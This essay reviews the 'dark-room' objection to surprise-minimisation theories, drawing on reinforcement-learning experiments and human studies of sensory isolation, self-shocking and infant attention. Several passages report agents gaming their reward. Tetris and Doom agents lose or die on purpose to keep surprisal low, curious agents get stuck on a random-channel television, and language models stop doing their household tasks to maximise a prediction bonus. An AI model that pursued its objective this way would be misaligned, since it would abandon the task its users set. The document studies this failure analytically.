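Berseth and colleagues also gave the Tetris agent a goal by filling its record with a picture of a checkerboard before the first move. The agent then arranged its pieces to imitate the picture. This supports Friston's reply to the dark-room objection, since agents with the same objective behaved differently when they started with different expectations. However, the researchers had to supply those expectations, as with the mountain car.

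Another experiment tested whether an agent would accept surprise now to avoid it later. Enemies chased the agent through a haunted house, and it could escape to a safe room through doors whose positions changed every episode. The best policy was to search for the doors, which increased surprise early on but greatly reduced it afterwards. Seth and colleagues had predicted this kind of trade-off. But with SMiRL alone, the agent did not explore enough to discover the safe room, and it did not learn to search until the researchers added a separate bonus for visiting new places.

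### Losing on purpose

The successes in Tetris and Doom depended on changes to the games, which Berseth and colleagues describe in an appendix. Without these changes, the Tetris agent quickly stacked its pieces in a single tower and lost. The Doom agents ended the game as soon as possible, because a new game returned them to a familiar starting state. The researchers therefore made the Doom agents invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they changed the game so that a loss emptied the board without ending the episode or resetting the record.

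Losing early in Tetris gave the agent a higher total reward because the reward at each step was the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so further steps could not raise the total. An agent that receives −5 per step finishes with −100 if it loses after 20 steps and −2,500 if it survives for 500.

This is a more serious problem for the theory than an agent that sits in the dark. The argument from survival links low surprisal to staying alive, but these agents kept their total surprisal low by dying, which stopped it from accumulating. A defender could reply that the theory concerns average rather than total surprisal. But Berseth and colleagues note that the quick tower also had low entropy, so minimizing the average might not have kept the Tetris agent alive.

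### Idleness in calm surroundings

Berseth and colleagues expected their method to produce skill only in environments that change on their own. To measure this, they compared the entropy of the states that different agents visit with the entropy under random play.

| Game | SMiRL agent, difference from random play | Novelty-seeking agent, difference from random play |
|---|---|---|
| Doom (*DefendTheLine*) | −43.1 | −0.3 |
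| Tetris | −11.9 | +1.5 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | +30.8 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | +17.2 |

In Doom and Tetris, random play is about as disorderly as novelty-seeking play, so an agent needs skill to lower the entropy. In Berzerk, random play is nearly as orderly as play by a SMiRL agent, so an agent trained to lower entropy has little to learn. Gravitar falls in between, because an agent can raise or lower the entropy considerably.

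*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, including Berseth, 2024) describes two simple worlds in which an agent that minimizes surprise behaves very differently. In a maze where nothing else moves, it stands still and never finds the exit, much as critics of the theory would expect. In a world where butterflies fly about at random, it hunts them down, because a caught butterfly can no longer change the scene. An agent that maximizes surprise reaches the exit of the maze but avoids the butterflies.

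Hugessen and colleagues then let an algorithm choose, before each episode, whether to reward surprise or penalize it. The algorithm favours whichever choice produces the larger change in final entropy, relative to that of a random agent. If random behaviour gives an entropy of 10, for example, an episode that ends at 4 scores 0.6 and one that ends at 13 scores 0.3. The algorithm learned to maximize surprise in the maze and minimize it in Tetris. It also chose to minimize surprise in a large field of butterflies, where the agent caught more than half of them. But in a small field, where both choices changed the entropy about equally, the algorithm settled on maximizing surprise, and the agent avoided the butterflies. An agent can therefore control the entropy of its surroundings without doing anything useful.

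*Of Mice and Machines*, a 2025 paper comparing artificial agents with real mice facing a predator, raises a related difficulty about caution. It tests SMiRL's reward and attributes the reward's limitations to penalizing surprise at every step. It proposes penalizing uncertainty about the value of the available actions instead. An animal might reasonably want to reduce that uncertainty before it runs.

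### A television in the maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, did the opposite of Berseth and colleagues and rewarded agents for errors in predicting what would happen next. The agents received no other reward in any of the 54 simulated environments. One version scored more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, and an agent in *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. The researchers suggest that curiosity works well in games because designers show players new things as they make progress.

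Burda and colleagues removed the signal that a game had ended, so dying only sent these agents back to the beginning. They generally avoided dying because they could already predict what would happen there, which is the same reason the SMiRL agents in Doom had sought death.

Rewarding agents for prediction error creates its own equivalent of the dark room, called the noisy-TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents that received only this reward never found it, while agents also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

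If the television has ten equally likely channels, each switch has a surprisal of 2.30 nats, however well the agent knows the television. A new room may be more surprising at first, but its surprisal falls as the agent learns about it. Prediction error does not distinguish what the agent has yet to learn from what nobody could predict. An agent that sought information gain instead would ignore the screen, as it would the flashing lamp in the T-maze.

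*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) both describe exploration that resists noise as an open problem. One approach, which the 2025 paper develops, is to reward an agent for improving its model instead of for making errors. But improvement is hard to measure, because a model can get better at predicting a random picture it has just seen without getting any better at predicting the next one. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent rewarded for the drop in its error after each update finished with a mean error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. The paper's own method, which adds a learned critic, brought the error below 3.0 more than 21,000 steps sooner.

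### One reward for both worlds

In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) try to get both kinds of behaviour from a single reward. Their agent, PRIME, receives a bonus for actions it has rarely tried in a given situation and a penalty for random outcomes. The bonus estimates information gain. PRIME should therefore explore while it has something to learn and then avoid unpredictability. They tested it in small versions of the maze and the butterfly world, with 15 runs for each learning method.

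| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement (curious where several models disagree) | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| RND (a novelty seeker) | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 0.79 |
| Agent trained on the task itself | 4.11 | 0.93 |

SMiRL failed in the maze again, and PRIME did reasonably well in both worlds. But RND, an older method that Berseth and colleagues had used for comparison, also did reasonably well in both, and it did better than PRIME in the maze. The two worlds are therefore a weak test of whether an agent needs PRIME's more complicated reward.

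PRIME's success in the maze also did not last, and by the end of training it reached the exit in only about 4 percent of episodes. Furutanpey and Dustdar predicted this decline, because the bonus disappears once the agent knows the maze and there is no randomness left to avoid. They write that the dark-room problem does not arise for PRIME, since nothing attracts it to states with low entropy. This is true of its reward, but once PRIME has nothing left to learn, it has no reason to leave a dark corner, like the T-maze animal that did not care about food.

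### A change of sign

*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* identifies the dark room problem in its own equations. The agent's memory is a graph in which each node stands for a situation the agent might be in, and each link gives the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. The agent predicts its next observation and strengthens the links that produced an unbroken run of correct predictions. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(ζG), where G is the expected free energy and ζ is a scaling parameter that is normally negative in active inference.

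The researchers wanted the agent to explore before they gave it a task, so they set its preferences to what its own model predicted, averaged over its possible actions. G then becomes the KL divergence between what the agent expects after a particular action and what it expects on average. When ζ is negative, the agent favours actions that have the usual result.

Suppose an agent in a dark room can wait, feel the wall or open the door, and at first does each a third of the time. Only opening the door leads to light, so the agent expects darkness with a probability of two thirds. G is 0.41 for waiting or feeling the wall and 1.10 for opening the door. If ζ is −1, the probability of opening the door falls to a fifth. The agent now expects light even less, so when it recalculates, the probability of opening the door falls to a ninth, then to a seventeenth, and eventually the agent hardly ever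 opens it. If ζ is +1, the probability of opening the door rises to a half, then alternates between a third and a half as the agent keeps recalculating.

The researchers derived the dark room from their formula and did not run exploring agents with a negative ζ. They tried values from 0 to 3 in a grid of nine squares. The grid had only four different smells, so an agent had to remember its route to work out where it was. By the end of training, agents that chose actions at random could make about 60 correct predictions in a row. Those with a ζ of 1 made 69, but those with a ζ of 3 made only 50, possibly because they did not return often enough to places they had already explored.

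Agents that pursued a goal from the start, with a ζ of −3, also reached 69 and learned faster on average. But when the researchers made all the agents act at random, the explorers had more reliable models. The middle half of the explorers predicted 36 to 40 steps in a row, compared with 25 to 39 for the goal-seekers.

Exploring first therefore helped, but the designers have to change the sign of ζ back when they give the agent a task. G is also a poor measure of how much the agent still has to learn. It soon levelled off in the exploring agents, whether or not their models were accurate, because it measures how unusual an action's result is, not how much the agent learns from it.

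### Language models

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models on household tasks in a text-based simulation and gave them a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. Their predictions became almost perfect, but they stopped completing tasks. Wang calls this a dark room and traces it to the training method, which compares several attempts at a task and divides the differences in reward by their spread. When every attempt fails, this division can make even a tiny prediction reward affect training as much as a task reward would. Without the division, the models did about as well as those that received no prediction reward.

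*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) connects active inference with training on human preferences. A model that only maximizes reward ends up producing only the highest-scoring text, so developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak and colleagues show that the best model then matches a target distribution, which weights each text's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose the original model gives two replies with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second earns one more unit of reward. The trained model always gives the second reply without the penalty, but does so 23 percent of the time with β = 1.

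In practice, the penalty does not always preserve variety. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a model could answer database questions in five styles, but after training with the usual penalty it mostly used one. Penalizing the divergence in the other direction preserved much more variety.

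## People in dark and monotonous rooms

Critics who raise the dark-room objection assume that people would leave a dark, monotonous room, and they have mostly treated this as too obvious to need evidence. Psychologists have collected evidence by paying people to lie in monotonous rooms and recording who left.

### Students and soldiers in isolation

Bexton, Heron and Scott, psychologists at McGill University, published the best-known of these experiments in 1954. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, students earned $20 a day for lying on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. The cubicle was lit, but the students wore translucent goggles that let in a foggy glow, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that dulled their sense of touch. According to a textbook figure from Macmillan, a fan and an air conditioner hummed throughout, and the students took breaks only for meals and the bathroom.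 They therefore had plenty of sensory input, but it hardly varied.

The students usually slept for the first few hours. Then they grew restless, whistled, talked to themselves and welcomed any interruption, even mental arithmetic over an intercom. Some saw visions, such as a procession of squirrels carrying sacks across the snow. Some lasted six days, while others quit after one despite the pay. *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron* also gives six days as the longest stay. It adds that Cameron, a psychiatrist who adapted the method, ran isolation studies of up to 35 days. Those stays are not evidence of what people prefer, because he used drugs and hypnosis.

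The US Army paid for a larger study, which Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) describe in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*. Of 551 soldiers who had just finished training, 401 volunteered to spend four days alone in a dark, soundproof cubicle measuring seven feet by nine. The researchers chose 176 of the volunteers at random for the cubicles and compared them with volunteers who lived normally on the base. Anyone in a cubicle could ask to leave at any time, and 65 men, or 37 percent, did.

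| Day | Men in isolation at the start of the day | Men who left that day | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 10 | 6 percent |
| 2 | 166 | 17 | 10 percent |
| 3 | 149 | 24 | 16 percent |
| 4 | 125 | 14 | 11 percent |

Most of those who left complained of boredom and restlessness. They could not sleep any more, or had run out of things to think about.

The cubicles came close to the Homeostatic Room that Sun and Firestone imagined sixty years later. Each had a foam-rubber bed, a chemical toilet, fresh air at 72 degrees Fahrenheit and a refrigerator stocked with water and a liquid diet, so nobody had to leave to stay alive. However, the men had also given up company, cigarettes and hot food, so the lack of stimulation may not explain every departure.

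Most of the men stayed for the full four days, but not necessarily because they liked it. Myers and colleagues had urged soldiers not to volunteer unless they seriously intended to finish, and those who left early felt guilty about it. Only half of the isolated men said they would be willing to do a second term, compared with seven in eight of the others. The volunteers were also a selected group. Some soldiers who refused to volunteer said that they disliked the dark or were too restless to do nothing for four days, and they would presumably have left sooner.

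The researchers also put 120 other soldiers in the cubicles for half an hour and asked them to predict what four days there would be like. These soldiers predicted a mood of 35.6, close to the 37.8 reported by the isolated men, who had rated their normal mood at about 61 on the same scale. The 120 soldiers were much worse at predicting specific thoughts and feelings, such as loneliness or worry. They correctly judged whether isolation would make each one more or less of a concern than usual in only 5 of 23 cases.

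This is a problem for anyone who thinks the men left because they were surprised, if surprise means a failed forecast. If the isolated men had made similar forecasts, they roughly expected their bad mood, yet over a third of them left. A defender can reply that the men would have got details wrong, or that they had a deeper expectation of light and company that the forecast did not affect. Defenders gave the second reply about thirst, and it has the same weakness here, because the study offers no way to measure the deeper expectation except by who left.

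The isolated men lost 4.5 pounds on average, and they often did not want to eat even when they felt hungry. This is a smaller difficulty for the theory. If a stubborn prediction of being fed makes people eat, it should have worked especially well on hungry men with food in a refrigerator a few steps away.

The results on sound are easier to reconcile with the theory. Soldiers tested during their isolation wanted to hear structured or meaningful sounds more than the other soldiers did, but meaningless noise annoyed them more. They were also more eager to hear information that contradicted their opinions. They behaved more like agents that value information than agents that seek unpredictable input for its own sake. The second kind should have welcomed the noise, like the artificial agents that got stuck in front of a television.

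### People who like the dark

People also choose darkness and silence. Some pay to float in a dark, quiet tank of warm salt water. Short sessions tend to relax them, but long or forced isolation can cause severe anxiety. Several of the Army's volunteers had looked forward to the cubicle as a chance to catch up on sleep or think through personal problems. Others volunteered because they were curious about how they would react.

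Flotation does not defeat the objection, which requires only that people do not stay in the dark. But it does show that darkness is not improbable or unpleasant in itself, contrary to some versions of Friston's reply. A defender of the reply would have to say that people expect an hour of darkness from time to time, followed by something else. A critic can say that people like to rest and get tired of resting. Both explanations fit a pleasant hour in a tank and an unpleasant four days in a cubicle. To choose between them, a researcher would need to find out how long a particular person expects to enjoy the tank, then test whether changing that expectation changes when they get out.

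### Fifteen minutes with a shock button

In 2014 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in *Science* that many people would rather give themselves electric shocks than sit alone with their thoughts. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reexamined the data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and reached a different conclusion.

In the shock experiment, participants first felt a mild shock and rated it. They then spent 15 minutes alone with instructions to entertain themselves by thinking, and could press a button to receive the shock again. Of the 42 participants who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 18 pressed the button at least once.

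Fox and colleagues point out that the other 24 never shocked themselves, and that only 17 percent of the 42 took more than two shocks. The 18 who pressed the button enjoyed the thinking period about as much as those who did not. When asked why they pressed it, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock or its effects, and four mentioned boredom. Most had been thinking about friends, beaches and the summer holidays. In seven earlier experiments by Wilson's team, 190 people had rated their enjoyment of just thinking at 5.21 on a nine-point scale whose midpoint was "somewhat enjoyable".

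In *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied that they had started with a similar hypothesis and given it up. Participants did not enjoy thinking very much even when they had time to prepare and could choose their topics in advance.

Later experiments confirmed that people press the button, but not that they do so to escape their thoughts. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), between 63 and 89 percent of participants shocked themselves. In one experiment, the researchers helped some participants think pleasant thoughts and others think unpleasant ones. Those with unpleasant thoughts enjoyed the period less, but this had no statistically significant effect on the shocks.

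Curiosity therefore seems the better explanation, at least for the original 18, and active inference can accommodate it. Suppose another shock would lower an agent's preference score by 0.4 nats but give it 0.5 nats of information about how the shock feels or how the agent will react. The agent presses the button, but stops if a further shock would give it only 0.2 nats. About 11 of the 18 stopped after one or two shocks, which fits this calculation. It also fits ordinary curiosity about an unpleasant experience, which fades once satisfied.

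The experiment is also weak evidence about dull rooms, because people can entertain themselves with their own thoughts. Fox and colleagues cite nine studies, with more than 4,300 participants, in which people found mind-wandering mildly pleasant on average. Fifteen minutes may be too short for people to tire of it, as some of the soldiers did.

### Infants and the middle range of surprise

Adults can say why they left a room, though their reasons may not be the real ones. Because infants can't explain their behavior, researchers can instead record when they look away and calculate the surprisal of what they were looking at. *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) used this method with infants of seven and eight months.

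In the first experiment, 42 infants watched a screen on which a patterned box repeatedly opened to reveal either a toy or nothing. The toy was always there the first time. After that it appeared with a fixed probability that ranged from zero to one across sequences. Each sequence continued until the infant looked away for one second or a minute had passed.

Kidd and colleagues calculated surprisal with a simple model that counts how often each outcome has occurred. The model counts each outcome once before the sequence starts, so the toy and the empty box are equally likely at first. If the toy has appeared in all ten reveals, its next appearance has a probability of 11/12 and a surprisal of 0.09 nats, while an empty box has a surprisal of 2.48. If the toy has appeared in four of the ten, its next appearance has a surprisal of 0.88.

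The infants were most likely to look away when surprisal was very low or very high, and least likely when it was about 0.87 nats (1.25 bits), a probability of 42 percent. In a second experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes with a different object in each, and the pattern was similar.

The effect was small in the first experiment. Each step on the standardized measure of squared surprisal made infants 5 percent more likely to look away, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). In the second experiment the figure was 31 percent, or 43 percent if the model also included which object had appeared just before. Each infant contributed many sequences, but the analysis did not account for differences between infants, so the first result in particular is fragile.

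Other research broadly supports this. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* reviews evidence that infants, children and adults all favour medium complexity. But in *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*, only older infants, not younger infants or toddlers, looked at a scene for longer or shorter depending on how many edges it contained. The number of edges is a different measure from surprisal, and the younger infants may have been unable to see some of the edges.

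An agent that minimized the surprisal of what it saw would watch the toy that always appears. The infants tended to turn away from that toy, which counts against the simplest version of the theory. They also turned away from the most surprising events, so they were not maximizing surprise. A defender of the theory would say that they were looking for information, since an infant has little to learn from a box that never changes and may be unable to learn from one that seems to make no sense.

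But over a long enough sequence, surprisal can stay the same while information gain falls. A toy that appears half the time has a surprisal of about 0.69 nats at every reveal, which is near the infants' favourite level. Yet an observer learns less and less about how often the toy appears, as with the bias of a coin after many tosses. Infants should therefore lose interest in this toy if they are after information, but keep watching, unless they get tired, if they like a moderate level of surprise for its own sake.

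Kidd and colleagues included a measure of the uncertainty remaining in their model's probability estimates. This measure did not improve the predictions in the first experiment and had no significant effect in the second. It is a rough substitute for information gain, and the samples were small, but the results do not support the view that the infants stopped looking because they had nothing left to learn.

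### Three explanations of novelty seeking

Schwartenbeck and colleagues, who used entropy to explain why people like variety in chocolate bars, add that a state is more valuable if it gives access to new ones, and a dark cubicle gives access to almost none. They suggest that the balance between entropy and utility may differ from person to person and may be related to sensation seeking. If so, researchers could estimate a person's balance from their choices of chocolate bars and use it to predict how long they would stay in a dark cubicle. This would test the explanation because the estimate would come from behaviour other than the behaviour being predicted.

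A reader of *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* asked Clark about plot twists and surprising music, and Clark replied with a partly historical explanation. Clark thinks evolution and learning give people general rules for choosing actions. Under the simplest rule, a state becomes less valuable the longer a person stays in it, which Clark equates with a prediction that the person will not stay anywhere for long. Clark uses the infants as an example of a more refined rule. Culture adds to these tendencies, because people use art, literature and science to teach one another what kinds of new experience to look for.

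The soldiers partly fit the simplest rule, since the share leaving each day rose from 6 to 16 percent over the first three days. It fell on the fourth, perhaps because the most restless had already gone. The effect of culture is harder to test. A monastery trains people to expect silence and repetition, so Clark's explanation covers monks as easily as filmgoers. The explanation would be informative only if a researcher could describe someone's training first and then predict what they would seek out.

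Clark returned to the subject in *A nice surprise?* (2018), where he described people's drive for self-actualization as "the most genuinely challenging incarnation of the Darkened Room worry". Sun and Firestone quote this passage with approval.

A third explanation is that people respond to how fast they reduce error compared with how fast they expected to. Van de Cruys and colleagues write that people more readily adopt a goal when they are doing better than expected at minimizing error, and that expecting such progress makes them prefer rich environments to dark rooms. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld have made a similar proposal. Suppose someone learning a piano piece starts an hour of practice with ten units of error and expects to finish with eight. If they finish with six, they have done two units better than expected, so they feel good and carry on. In a dark room they have almost no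 error to reduce, so if they are used to reducing it by two units an hour, they fall about two units short of what they expect.

This proposal explains why an easily predicted room should feel bad, without mentioning food or light. But a person who has spent long enough in the room may come to expect no progress, and so stop being disappointed. The proposal also changes what people are trying to achieve. An agent that minimizes error will keep it at two units if it can, whereas an agent that seeks fast reductions has a reason to let its error rise to ten in order to reduce it again, although its average error will be higher.

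### A poem, a rollercoaster and a last journey

Sun and Firestone mention people who reread a cherished poem, although this barely improves their predictions. Under Schwartenbeck and colleagues' formula, the merit of rereading depends largely on what else there is to read. Suppose a reader's preferences give the loved poem a probability of 0.5 and each of ten unread poems 0.05. Always rereading the loved poem has a value of ln 0.5, or −0.69. Picking one of the others at random has an entropy of 2.30 and an expected utility of −3.00, so its value, the sum of the two, is also −0.69. The reader does best by spending half their time on the loved poem and dividing the other half equally among the rest, which has a value of zero.

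This seems a fair description of many readers, but the only reason to reread is the 0.5, which just measures how much the reader loves the poem. Schwartenbeck and colleagues admit that their formula is not enough to explain the appreciation of fine art.

Clark could say that a literary education teaches people to expect new discoveries in old poems. The proposal about rates of error reduction also needs readers to come across something unexpected, because a reader who already knows every word and every thought they will have about the poem cannot reduce error faster than expected. Both explanations would therefore suggest that people enjoy rereading most when they have forgotten a little or notice something new. An experimenter could ask readers to guess each line before they see it and to report any new thoughts afterwards. If people who guessed every line and noticed nothing new enjoyed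 the poem as much as anyone, neither explanation would account for their enjoyment.

The rollercoaster is a less serious counterexample than it looks. A rider who can see the track knows that the drop is coming, so the drop has very low surprisal, like the elephant at the magic show. It is harder to explain why someone whose body supposedly expects to be safe and upright would queue for the ride. Schwartenbeck and colleagues would have to give falling a high prior probability when the rider is strapped into a seat and a very low one on a cliff path. Those probabilities are a reasonable description of what people want, but they are inferred from what people do.

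The third explanation accounts for rides better. Error in the rider's bodily predictions may rise sharply during the drop and then fall very quickly. Another reader of Clark's blog suggested that plot twists work similarly, with the stress of the twist increasing the relief when the story resolves. Clark doubted that a large prediction error is always stressful, since the visual system may go through many large errors before it settles on an image. The explanation also implies that a ride should lose its appeal once the rider knows exactly how quickly the relief will come. Some riders do get bored, but those who love a ride often rejoin the queue immediately.

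A dying patient who takes a long-postponed trip has no time to use what they learn. This is not a problem for Schwartenbeck and colleagues' formula, which values outcomes whether or not they are useful later. But if the value of a place depends partly on where one can go next, that part must shrink as life runs out, so the dying should care less than others about keeping their options open and more about what they like best. The trip fits the formula if the patient has always wanted to take it, but otherwise the formula gives no particular reason to choose it over another afternoon in familiar surroundings.

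Clark can point out that bucket lists are a cultural invention, and that people may keep following expectations they acquired when they had decades left to live. On the third account, the pleasure of the journey comes from progress along the way, so it does not matter that the patient will soon die. Kindness to strangers at the end of life would be harder to explain, because it is not obvious which error the patient is reducing, unless they expect themselves to be kind.

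### Findings that could count against the theory

A defender of surprise minimization can explain most of this evidence by adding an expectation. They might say that the soldiers left because they expected light and company, that the infants looked away because they expected a moderate flow of information, and that the patient travelled because they expected to be the sort of person who sees the world. None of these explanations is absurd, but each was added after the behaviour was known. Nobody has yet derived the infants' 0.87 nats, or the 37 percent of soldiers who left, from a description of the organism and its niche, as Van de Cruys and colleagues say should be possible.

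A stronger test of the theory would change only what people expect. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to spend a month in quiet or busy surroundings, then use a separate task to check that this had changed what the volunteers find surprising. If people leave dull rooms because of expectations learned from experience, those from the quiet surroundings should stay in the cubicle longer. They might instead leave sooner because the month had left them short of stimulation. A defender of the theory could then say that the expectation of variety is innate and that a month of quiet cannot change it, but would have to give up the claim that people learn this preference from their usual surroundings.
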